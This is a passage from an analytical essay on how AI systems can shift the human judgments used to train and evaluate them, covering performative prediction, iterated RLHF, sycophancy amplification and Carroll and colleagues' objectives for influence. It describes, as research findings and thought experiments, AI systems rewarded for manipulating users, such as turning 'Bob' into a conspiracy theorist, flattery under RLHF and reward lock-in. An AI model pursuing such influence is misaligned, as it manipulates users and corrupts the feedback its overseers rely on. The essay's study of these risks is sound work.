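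The pull works equally well toward a bad reference. If the guidance were at 0.5, people and model would both settle there, further from where the people started than the model alone would have taken them. The pull also has to continue, because if someone moved the people back to 0 only once, after both had settled at 0.2, the loop would carry both to 0.04.

Nobody has measured these shares for a real assistant, and people's judgments don't all shift in the same way. People may also trust an assistant more or less as they get to know it. A theorem discussed later addresses how much mutual trust entrenches a false belief. The calculation also optimistically assumes that retraining never makes the model favor something more strongly than people do. If 73 of 100 evaluators prefer letters like B, a model that maximizes the reward will write such letters every time, unless the penalty for departing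 from its starting point prevents this.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze this kind of amplification for sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user already believes. They show that optimization increases sycophancy when biased human preferences give a higher average reward to answers that agree with the user. In their computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted behavior in every configuration. An assistant that overshoots in this way would give its users a more extreme version of the standard they had just taught it.

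### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of models that change what they predict. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a source that stays the same whatever model developers choose. In performative prediction, each model θ leads to its own data, D(θ), once people act on its predictions. Developers usually respond by retraining. They fit a new model to the latest data, deploy it, collect the resulting data, and fit again.

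A model θ is stable if no other model would have a lower error on D(θ), the data that θ produced. Retraining on that data then returns the same model. θ is optimal if its error on D(θ) is no higher than any other model's error on the data that other model would produce. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that stability concerns predictions judged in hindsight, while optimality is a counterfactual claim about the data other models would have produced.

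Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Their formula also fits the charity's letters, with some invented numbers. Half the letters have a deadline chosen by the sender. If the model predicted 50% for every letter, evaluators would flag 70% of the letters with such a deadline and 30% of the others. But evaluators see the predictions and are influenced by them. For every percentage point that the model's prediction for the deadline letters is above 50%, the share of those letters they flag rises by 0.2 percentage points. For every point that its prediction for the other letters is below 50%, the share of those they flag falls by 0.2 points.

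| Model | Prediction for deadline letters | Share evaluators then flag | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to uninfluenced judgments | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

A developer who starts with the 70% model finds that evaluators now flag 74%. After retraining, the developer finds that they flag 74.8%, and further retraining soon brings the figure to 75%. At that point the predictions match the judgments exactly and retraining changes nothing, even though the model itself caused 5 of the 75 points. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality cannot be refuted with the data it induces. That property does little to show whether the model should have influenced those data.

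The model is "optimal" only in having the lowest prediction error, and it is no better guide to what is right. Its prediction is more than 6 points too high, but its error is still the lowest because it pushes evaluators closer to unanimity, which makes them easier to predict. A developer who pursued the optimal model for an alignment target would gain by making evaluators more alike.

Stable models can also be very bad by the theory's own measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares them to people in an echo chamber, who hear their own ideas confirmed and can't tell whether those ideas are reasonable outside it. The paper constructs cases in which the only stable model is the worst one available. In one version, a model has a single parameter, and each retraining cuts it by a quarter, so it approaches zero. Each new model has the lowest possible error on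 the latest data, but its error on the data it then produces is higher than the previous model's was. The model with a parameter of zero has the highest error of all.

Miller and colleagues also describe a self-fulfilling case in which every model is stable. Whatever the model predicts becomes true on average, so the data support any model the developer deploys. They give the example of students who stop studying because someone predicted they would fail an exam.

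The two-share calculation is self-fulfilling in the same sense, since people and model can settle at any position where they agree. The coin has only one such position, because the evaluators keep their own inclination to flag 70% and respond only to the current prediction. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. This assumption fits a borrower facing an interest rate better than an evaluator who keeps a learned concept after the model is gone. A DeepMind model, discussed with the fourth view, deals with norms that change over time.

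Retraining reliably reaches a stable model if predictions influence the data only weakly and smoothly. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call that assumption "patently false in practice". For instance, doctors may treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, so a tiny change in a prediction can make a large difference to a patient's health. Without the assumption, a stable model may not exist, or finding one may take an impractical amount of computation.

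Farina and Perdomo use a looser kind of stability instead. The developer keeps a collection of models and picks one at random to make predictions, and the collection is stable if no single model would have done better on all the resulting data. Developers can always find such a collection, however the predictions affect people. This helps a company that wants to stop endless retraining, but it also strengthens the critics' case. Since developers can reach stability even when the influence on people is harmful, stability is no evidence that the influence was harmless.

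*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models induce. This aim is reasonable for a bank that wants accurate forecasts, but a developer who wants to know what people value needs more, because people's judgments are supposed to be evidence of their values.

### Repeated rounds of human feedback

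The best-known reason for repeating the feedback process is that a language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied whether repetition stops this. They put small language models through four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a labeler compared the latest model's answers, and then the researchers trained a new reward model.

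In the first round, heavy training pushed the reward model's scores up while the labeler's scores collapsed. Later reward models agreed more closely with the labeler, and most of this gap closed. The gains leveled off after three rounds, and a little exploitation remained after four. The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the language model from the same initial version each time. Language models that continued from an overtrained version often failed to recover.

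This is good evidence that repeated feedback corrects a model when the standard doesn't change. But the labeler was a larger reward model standing in for people, and it never changed. In the two-share calculation, *a* was zero, so the model could only converge on the labeler's position. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when the language model teaches its labelers between rounds.

Wolf and colleagues point out that their setup is still a case of performative prediction, because each reward model changes the language model, which changes the answers that the next reward model has to score. They add that retraining may not settle quickly, since a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the language model. In their experiment, the answers shifted but the standard for judging them stayed fixed. With human evaluators, the standard could shift too. Keeping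 old comparisons would then mix the evaluators' earlier and later standards. That might slow the drift in their standard, but the experiment could not test this.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, calls this second kind of shift "performative target shift". An AI system's actions influence the preferences and values by which people later evaluate it. For example, widespread use of AI systems might make people more willing to accept ones that act on their own. Großmann treats this as separate from the problems of deciding what an AI should be aligned with and finding out what people want. Even if a developer solved both, the answers could change after deployment, partly because of the system.

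Großmann also describes research on predictive policing, where a program sends more officers to an area, the officers record more crime there, and the program learns to send still more. This loop can escalate even if the records accurately reflect the crime rate wherever officers go. Likewise, evaluators could report exactly what they think in every round and still be part of a loop that misleads the developer.

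*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* is a position paper and doesn't measure how much any target has shifted. Großmann uses the idea to argue that nobody can permanently certify a system as aligned. This seems right for the charity's assistant, which scores 86 by the judgments people made before using it and 96 by those they made afterward. But the term only describes the shift, not which score should count.

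### Every concept has a teacher

One objection to this view is that people learn nearly all their concepts from others, so excluding taught judgments would exclude nearly all judgments. Parents, schools and newspapers taught the evaluators what manipulation was long before the assistant did. OpenAI's staff taught InstructGPT's contractors to reward admissions of uncertainty.

Critics can accept all of this, because they object to what happens after the lesson. OpenAI's staff could recognize InstructGPT's hedging over simple questions as a fault because they hadn't trained themselves to match the contractors' choices, and their idea of a good answer came from elsewhere. If both the staff and the contractors had learned from InstructGPT that hedging is a sign of care, the same answers would have looked fine to them.

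The difference is that the model learns from people it has taught. When evaluators pick up a mistake from the model, they stop marking it as wrong, so their comparisons no longer contain the information that could have corrected the model. The same problem can arise without AI. A profession that trains its own examiners may stop noticing its shared errors, and a lecturer may get excellent ratings from students who learned in the lectures what good teaching looks like. Outsiders and rival schools provide some correction because they learned their standards from other people.

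An assistant with millions of users could weaken that correction. Evaluators who learned from many different people make different mistakes, but those who all learned from one assistant are likely to share its mistakes, and adding more evaluators like them doesn't correct those. Learning from several assistants may help less than hoped if the assistants resemble each other, as GPT-4 and Llama did on the New York quotes.

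The circularity doesn't imply, as some critics might claim, that training rewards a model for teaching people to approve of it. In the standard method, answers are scored by a reward model that stays fixed during the round, so an answer doesn't score higher for changing how someone will judge later. Training would create that incentive if developers used approval collected after the model's influence had taken effect, but the circularity arises without it.

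The circularity also doesn't show that a taught concept is wrong, only that people who learned it from a model can't confirm that the model is right by applying it. Four grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero, and if they had gone on to win more games by using them, the wins would have been evidence for the concepts, regardless of their source. The charity has no such test for whether letter A is manipulative, so it would need either judges who didn't learn the word from the assistant or some reason to trust how the others learned it.

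## The view that the target should be judgment free of the AI's influence

If an assistant has influenced how its evaluators judge, one remedy is to train and test it on judgments it didn't influence. The charity would use what its evaluators thought of the letters before they used the assistant, or what they would think today if they had never used it. Supporters of this view only have to claim that the assistant had no part in these judgments, not that the judgments are right, for agreement with them to count as evidence again. The unaided crowd's labels in the New York experiment served as this kind of check on GPT-4.

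Supporters also worry that an AI trained to satisfy people's future judgments may do better by changing those judgments than by improving its work. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, though her earlier self might have found this horrifying. If the target were Alice's original judgment, the assistant would get no reward for her later contentment.

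People's judgments before they used the AI can differ from the judgments they would have made later without it. Suppose the charity's evaluators liked letter A in January, and in March a newspaper exposed a string of fake matching offers. The charity has a record of their January judgment, but that judgment predates the exposé. If they had never used the assistant, their December judgment would take the exposé into account, but the charity can only estimate what that judgment would be.

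### A model in which judgments change

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov decision process, a model in which a system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the step. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind a person might be in. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

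- S, the possible states of the world, such as which letter is on the screen
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′, starting from s and θ
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives that step

A cognitive state covers anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. An evaluator who learns the phrase "false clock" keeps the same reward function unless they start to judge some letter differently, for example by counting letter A as manipulative.

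The model also needs a definition of influence. Carroll and colleagues compare what happens under the AI's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with what would happen under a policy of always doing nothing. Even with an inactive AI, people's judgments change over time, and the model represents this as a probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states. A policy π influences the person if it leads to a different distribution:

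P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | do nothing)

An objective is a formula for scoring whole courses of events. It creates an incentive to influence people if every policy that maximizes it influences them. This influence can be an unintended side effect, as when an assistant that is only trying to write good letters changes what evaluators mean by "manipulative."

### The conspiracy example

In the main example of Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If the AI then does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. Bob scores the two actions as follows:

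| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Each row covers every step, including those when Bob is in the other state. In his natural state, he wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them. As a conspiracy theorist, he always wants to see them, even when he has stopped believing them. No policy is best by both sets of scores, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

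Each step is now a day, scored by what Bob thinks on that day. He starts in his natural state. Over two days, doing nothing scores 10 + 10 = 20, while showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three days, doing nothing scores 30 and showing him the theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The gap then grows by 90 with each extra day. An AI that plans at least three days ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start.

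Most readers will feel that the first row should count and the second shouldn't, but the same table also fits a different story. Ruth, an invented evaluator at the charity, has never noticed that some fundraising letters make refusing to give feel like a public act. The assistant can mark the passages that do this. Ruth can see the pressure for herself after a day with the marks, but she loses that ability after a day without them. Before she can see it, she finds the marks distracting and insulting to honest colleagues, so she scores a day with marks −100 and a day without them 10. Once she can see it, she scores a day with marks 100 and a day without them −100, because she knows what she might miss.

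Ruth's case has the same numbers as Bob's, and her judgments change in the same way, so any formula that uses only this mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would say that in Ruth's case the assistant should mark the letters, and that her later judgment is the one to trust. Carroll and colleagues make the point with an AI personal trainer. When Diana is tired, she doesn't want the AI to nudge her into exercising, but once she is energized, she wants it to nudge her always. They conclude that even if there is a correct answer in each case, the mathematical structure alone may not reveal it.

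The model leaves out facts such as whether the conspiracy theories are false and the marks accurate, and one could object that these facts matter. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the cases, but they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information from people in practice. Bob would also say that he had learned to see a hidden pattern. We call Ruth's concept useful because the story describes it that way, but an evaluator inside the feedback loop has no such description to rely on.

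### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose judgment they use and how much influence they allow. The table below applies them to ten days with Bob, who starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Judgment that counts | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's on each day | 100 | 800 |
| Final | Bob's at the end, applied to all ten days | 100 | 1,000 |
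| Initial | Bob's at the start, applied to all ten days | 100 | −1,000 |
| Natural shifts | What Bob's would be each day without the AI | 100 | −1,000 |
| Privileged | One the designer chooses | 100 or −1,000 | −1,000 or 1,000 |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's on each day, with no influence allowed | 100 | Ruled out |
| Myopic | Bob's today, ignoring later days | 10 | −100 |
| Unanimous | That of every Bob who could exist | Allowed | Ruled out |

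With these numbers, the initial, natural, constrained, myopic and unanimous objectives all protect Bob, but they would also leave Ruth unable to see the pressure in the letters.

### Present and final judgment

The real-time objective seems to respect people because it lets those living through each day score it. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to using this objective. When an AI-derived concept spreads among the charity's evaluators, an assistant with this objective adjusts its letters to suit them. But the assistant can also raise its score by spreading whichever concepts make people easier to please.

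Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with the cooking game Overcooked, in which a person and a robot put onions into pots and carry finished soups to a counter on plates. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate. Suppose players come to enjoy whichever job they do. A player who likes handling onions has three chances to be happy per soup, while one who likes handling plates has only one. A robot that maximizes real-time reward would block the plates until the player switched to onions.

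They also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and a particular action by the AI permanently moves them from one to the other. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, influence becomes optimal once the AI plans far enough ahead. The reward can rise even if the person objects to the influence in both states. In another of their examples, a person gives inaction a reward of 5 and influence 0 before the change, and 25 and 20 after it, so they always prefer that the AI do nothing. But over ten days, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing the person on every day but the last earns 185. A concept that made evaluators more generous toward every letter would have this effect, whether or not they wanted to learn it.

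Lowering Bob's score from −100 to −1,000 would protect him for only up to 12 days, even if −100 understates his objection, as a defender of the real-time objective might say. From the 13th day onward, showing him conspiracy theories earns more. Bob would have to lower his score again for every longer horizon, and the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in reply, which Carroll and colleagues compare to strategic voting. The objective works only if scores from different states of mind measure the same thing, and nobody has established that they do.

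The final objective is attractive because people often understand an experience better afterward. But it restrains influence even less, because it ignores the objections people had at the start. An AI can make its whole record look good by changing the standards people hold at the end, and in Bob's case this is worthwhile for the AI even over a single day. If the assistant had changed what the charity counts as "manipulative" over a year, the charity would judge every letter it had sent by the new standard.

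Carroll and colleagues say that standard RLHF resembles this objective, because evaluators judge an answer after reading it. Training could therefore reward a model for flattery, sounding authoritative or hiding information. This influence happens within a single answer, so it is compatible with the earlier point that a fixed reward model gives an answer no credit for changing how people judge later answers.

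For that reason, Carroll and colleagues also compare RLHF to the myopic objective, which ignores the future. A myopic assistant won't spend months teaching evaluators a convenient concept, because it isn't rewarded for the later result. But it follows whatever they currently think, so if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. It may also influence people by accident. For example, it may show users clickbait because that gets the most clicks today, without taking into account that they will later become disillusioned with the service, as a system that plans ahead would.

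A system can also be less myopic than it looks. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommender systems that choose one video at a time but predict how long the user will keep watching in that session. Developers then retrain the predictor on the viewing that followed its earlier choices. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session. Likewise, if the charity chose each letter by predicting how satisfied evaluators would be next quarter, retraining could teach the assistant to prepare evaluators for future letters.

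### Initial judgment

The initial objective scores everything by the person's judgment at the start. A developer who trains a reward model once and then optimizes against it for a long time does something similar. If the charity's evaluators later adopt the assistant's wider sense of "manipulative", their change of mind doesn't affect the scores, and the assistant keeps writing letters like A. Supporters of an anchor want this result if the new concept is a mistake.

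The objective does the same when the change is an improvement. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose reward model reflects what its user, Charlie, approved of when he began. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may encourage them even if he was bound to question them later.

This can lead to what they call reward lock-in, where the AI keeps a person unnaturally in one state. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when his judgment is measured, the best policy under this objective is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers by chance and asks the AI to stop, the best policy is to convert him back, because the objective uses only his initial judgment. Retraining the reward model may not help, since Bob, once converted, will tell the developers that he likes things as they are. A person's "initial" judgment is also just the judgment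 they had when the developer collected it, and an earlier AI may already have shaped it. If the charity's evaluators learned to judge from last year's assistant, anchoring this year's assistant to their judgment would preserve the old assistant's concepts.

Lock-in can also mean preventing people from learning. Suppose a player in the cooking game at first cares only about plates and wanders over to the onions. Dropping an onion in a pot on the way back would raise the team's score, but it would also start to make the player care about onions. The player would then carry fewer plates, which is bad by their initial judgment, so a robot that maximizes initial reward would stop them from using the onion. Similarly, an assistant with this objective might have reason to withhold a useful distinction from evaluators, if people who knew it would then interfere with the letters they used to prefer.

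An AI that gets no credit for changing people's judgments can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he is a poet, he will hate it and score each step −10. By Derek's initial judgment, the best policy is still to make him a poet and keep him one, even though he will then reject that judgment. The AI changes his values because the outcome he wanted comes with a different state of mind.

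Concepts can work the same way. Suppose the charity's evaluators want above all to catch every invented deadline. The assistant can best serve that wish by teaching them to read letters with great suspicion. They then catch every invented deadline, but also come to hate letters they used to be proud of, including honest ones. Their original judgment led them to reward the lesson, even though they had not approved of this effect on them.

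### What people would have judged without the AI

The natural-shifts objective is meant to avoid lock-in by letting the target change as it would have without the AI. Each day, it averages the scores of the person's possible cognitive states, weighted by how likely each would be if the AI had done nothing. If the newspaper exposé would have turned an evaluator against letter A in March, the evaluator counts as opposed to it from March on. A concept that came only from the assistant gets no weight.

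A variation on Ruth's case shows how the weights work. Suppose there is a 40% chance that she would have noticed the pressure in the letters by now even without the assistant. Marking them then scores 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20, and leaving them unmarked scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34. Marking is the better choice, although she probably wouldn't have learned the concept on her own. At 30%, marking scores −40 and leaving them unmarked scores −23, so leaving them unmarked is better. The switch comes at about 35%. What the assistant should do therefore depends on an estimate of how likely Ruth would have been to notice the pressure without it.

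This objective also excludes any improvement that people wouldn't have reached by themselves. If nobody would ever have worked out AlphaZero's ideas without AlphaZero, grandmasters' approval of those ideas could never count. And it leaves some incentives to influence people in place. Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI, so the objective still favors making him an unhappy poet.

The baseline of doing nothing is also hard to define for a real system. A recommender system has to show its users something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. For a chatbot with millions of users, "without the AI" might mean that people use last year's version, a competitor's chatbot or no chatbot at all. If they would have used a competitor's, their judgments would still be influenced by an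 AI, just not this one. Archived judgments and evaluators who have not used the system, discussed later as practical anchors, can only approximate the baseline.

Carroll and colleagues still think the comparison is useful for analysis, and argue that designers should be more careful about influence where the baseline is especially hard to define. This advice is reasonable, but the charity can't use it to decide which history to compare with.

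### Forbidding influence, or requiring everyone's consent

Under the constrained objective, the AI pursues people's present satisfaction but may use only policies that leave their judgments to develop exactly as they would have without it. No AI-derived concept could spread if it changed anyone's evaluations. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this constraint. An assistant that explains its revisions to evaluators would probably soon violate it.

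Their other proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence under a condition they call unambiguous desirability, which requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every cognitive state the person could reach. From the policies that meet this condition, the AI picks one that can't be improved for any of these states without making it worse for another or breaking the condition. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three consider staying undecided the worst outcome, so the AI may push Taylor toward either career.

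This is the only one of the eight objectives that includes a test of consent for new concepts. Ruth's original scores fail it because, before the lesson, she much prefers unmarked letters. Suppose she had found the marks mildly interesting and given a day with them 12 instead of −100. She would then prefer marking to no marking both before and after the lesson, and the assistant could teach her. The test never adds her earlier scores to her later ones, so it doesn't matter whether they are on the same scale.

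The condition's weakness is that it allows too many vetoes. It covers every cognitive state that the AI could bring about, including those it never does. If an assistant could talk Ruth into hating the marks, that possible Ruth can veto them. The more persuasive an assistant is, the less it may do, because it could bring about more states in which people would object. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings the only permissible policy will be to do nothing. They suggest that this might be a reason to ask whether to build the system at all.

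They find that none of the eight objectives avoids both unwanted influence and excessive caution. They add that people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to weigh a person's changing selves, and they hope that AI systems might do the same. But their analysis assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how it changes. A real developer would have to learn this from evaluators, which makes choosing an objective harder.

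### Coherent extrapolated volition

The privileged objective scores every step by one judgment that the designer considers correct, even if no one ever holds it. If the designer chooses well, an AI-derived concept counts exactly as much as it should. But the objective doesn't specify how to choose that judgment. Derek's case also applies here, because pursuing the chosen judgment can still push the actual person away from that judgment.

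Carroll and colleagues place an older and more ambitious proposal in this group, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote while at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization. Yudkowsky proposes that a future AI of enormous power should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and aim for that. His first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew the facts.

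He defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and should discount wishes that are unpredictable (he calls this spread) or self-contradictory (muddle). If humanity turns out to want nothing coherent, the project should fail safely and not force an answer.

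For the charity, this would mean asking how the evaluators would judge letter A if they knew who chose the deadline, knew how donors felt about it a year later, and had plenty of time to think. The AI would start from their untaught judgment and could correct it without persuading them of anything. That is an advantage over the initial objective, which keeps people's mistakes. Yudkowsky rejects giving people of the past a simple veto. He points out that if Americans of 1800 had been shown the America of 2000, many would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some abolitionists might have come to doubt abolition because it led there. Their first reaction is a worse guide than what they would have thought after learning and reflecting.

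Nobody knows how to compute such a volition. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that models each person's mind in as much detail as necessary, adds new knowledge, lets the modeled person think for a year, and looks at the opinions they hold after fifty years of growing up. Carroll and colleagues are skeptical that anyone can determine a person's ideal judgment. A developer would have to either infer it from flawed feedback or put people in an ideal state of mind. Inferring it would require learning people's biases, but earlier work has shown that no method can do this in general. Some philosophers' accounts of the ideal state require omniscience.

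### Does "knew more" include an AI's concepts?

The diamond is an easy case because Fred already has the concepts of a box and a diamond and only lacks a fact. In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and he is asked what the code of a friendly AI should look like. To answer, Fred would need new skills, fields of knowledge that his people lack, and answers to moral questions he doesn't know how to ask. Yudkowsky thinks this would take years of education, and he wonders whether today's Fred would recognize the person he would become.

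The forum essay *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* similarly contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a modern computer scientist. The computer scientist might want to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, could end up with every cell off. The hunter-gatherer can neither share nor reject this wish because he lacks the concepts needed to form it. Knowing more would therefore give him new things to want as well as better ways to get what he already wants.

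So "knew more" has to include new concepts. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss concepts that only an AI could supply, but his text doesn't exclude them. He says the AI would use its own knowledge, such as which box holds the diamond, to work out what Fred would want. If it also knew a better way to sort fundraising letters, evaluators who "knew more" would presumably know it too.

His notion of distance limits how much such concepts should count. A volition is at short distance if people would readily agree with it once it was explained, at medium distance if they would need long education and argument before it became obvious, and at long distance if they would find it incomprehensible. He suggests giving distant selves strong power to veto actions and much weaker power to demand them. If our remote descendants would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that may be a reason not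 to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but it is no reason to fill our lives with them. Elsewhere in the essay, he decides that his rules for weighing wishes belong to a world people might later choose, and not necessarily to the AI's starting design.

In the charity's case, the suggestion would give objections more weight than praise. If better-informed evaluators would object to letter A because of a concept that today's evaluators can't grasp, the charity would have a reason to hold the letter back. If they would praise a letter because of such a concept, the charity would have little reason to send it. This is a cautious way to use concepts that people haven't adopted, but it relies on the AI to report accurately what the better-informed evaluators would think.

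Relying on the AI in this way makes the method circular again. The AI chooses which concepts to add and predicts what people would make of them. If it already sorts letters by its own idea of manipulation, its model of a wiser evaluator may do so too. The evaluator's judgment, which was supposed to be independent, will then agree with the AI's because both use the AI's idea of manipulation. Yudkowsky's idea of spread offers a partial check. If teaching the modeled evaluators the same concepts in a different order leads to different verdicts, the AI shouldn't act on any of them. But this check would miss an error that appears in every version. Yudkowsky also considers appointing a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop the project.

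The starting point also matters. Yudkowsky insists that extrapolation has to begin from people's present idea of wisdom, because the AI has no other guide to what counts as improvement. If people got that idea from an AI, the extrapolation is influenced by the AI from the start. He would let people exclude desires they don't want their volition to reflect, so an evaluator who learned where a concept came from could reject it. But the conspiracy theorist in Bob's story would keep his beliefs. Avoiding the AI's influence would require starting from people as they were before it, or as they would have been without it.

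Yudkowsky also thinks that an AI with this aim shouldn't argue with people, or even show them its reasoning. He says people should invent their own philosophies, and that being able to consult their extrapolated selves would harm them. This protects their judgment from the AI, but Kim recommends the opposite. An AI might act on concepts that nobody has learned, and people could then judge only the results. The conflict is especially strong for medium-distance volitions, because people would need a long education to see that the AI was right, and the AI would be the obvious teacher.

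### Whether people had a judgment to return to

All these proposals assume that people have settled preferences that the AI's influence could disturb and that a researcher only has to measure. Kanwal and Tran (2026) dispute this in *Constructive Alignment*. Drawing on decades of work in psychology and economics, they argue that people have preferences in several layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identities to lasting values, and that the layers can conflict. An evaluator may enjoy letter A, want the money it brings in, and dislike being someone who sends it. Going back to the judgment she had before she used the assistant doesn't settle which layer to use.

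They also argue that people form many preferences as they answer questions. In a classic experiment, people judged a medical treatment more favorably when its description gave the odds of survival instead of the equivalent odds of death. Making a choice can also change later preferences, mostly when the original ones were weak or uncertain. People are likely to form preferences this way when a concept is new. Before the assistant distinguished deadlines that senders choose from deadlines that events impose, evaluators may have had no view on the difference. Asking them about it would have taught them the distinction.

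Supporters of an anchor can accept most of this. A question's wording may shape the answer, but a researcher who writes the question without the AI's help still gets an answer the AI didn't shape. Researchers can use such answers to test whether the assistant has moved people's judgments on letters like A, but the answers don't provide a complete target. In many cases, people may have had no earlier judgment to recover, and they might have formed any of several equally plausible ones.

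Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, rather than match preferences at a single moment. Among other conditions, they ask that people endorse the changes on reflection, that the changes have a sound basis in knowledge, and that there be limits to guard against manipulation. Measuring how far someone has moved from an uninfluenced baseline could help enforce such a limit, but it couldn't show whether the move was good, since Bob and Ruth move equally far from theirs. Judging that requires a theory of legitimate change, which the fourth view is meant to provide.

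## The view that the target should change as people change

An AI that kept matching people's past judgments would treat anything they learned afterward as a mistake. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses a concept such an AI would have missed. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept groping her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she couldn't find words for why she had left. She said her reasons were personal, and she didn't get the benefits. She later met other women with similar experiences at work, and they came up with the term "sexual harassment" while planning to speak out.

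Fricker argues that Wood suffered from a gap in people's shared concepts. Before the term existed, people could pass off the professor's conduct as flirting and a woman's objection as a lack of humor. The term helped them see what many separate incidents had in common, and that the harasser was the one at fault.

Most people who use the concept today learned it from others, and it improved their judgment. An assistant trained once on the workplace judgments of 1970 would have kept giving advice that fit those judgments. But the case doesn't show that concepts learned from an AI are equally good, because Wood and the others had lived through what they were naming and, unlike an AI product, hadn't been trained to win approval.

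### Deciding for a future self

Some choices change the values people use to judge them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers experiences that teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. People without children can't fully know what it would be like, and they can't assume they will want the same things afterward. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero conclude that an AI that anchors people to their present values may keep them from experiences that would have helped them grow.

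Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that people weigh the values of their past, present and expected future selves and choose the option with the best weighted total. Take Ruth, the invented evaluator who values the assistant's marks only once she can see the pressure in the letters. If her later self gets more than about 35% of the weight and her earlier self gets the rest, the assistant should mark the letters. The values she would gain from the lesson can then help justify it before she has had it. But Bob's scores are the same as Ruth's, so under the same weights an AI should turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Pettigrew's rule can treat the two cases differently only if there is a reason to give Bob's later self less weight.

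Tomašev and colleagues observe that an AI that learns only from someone's history gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. An AI that instantly adopted every new judgment would ignore both past and future selves.

### A model of people, assistants and changing norms

In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a mathematical model of assistants whose users live in a changing society. The model gives V, M and E each a position on many scales of value. V is what the user values now, and M is the assistant's picture of what the user values. E, the environment, is the set of values that would serve the user best under current conditions. For example, one scale might be how cautious a charity is about deadlines, and E would rise on that scale as donors grew tired of them.

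At each step, the positions change as follows:

new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + s(N − V) + a small random change

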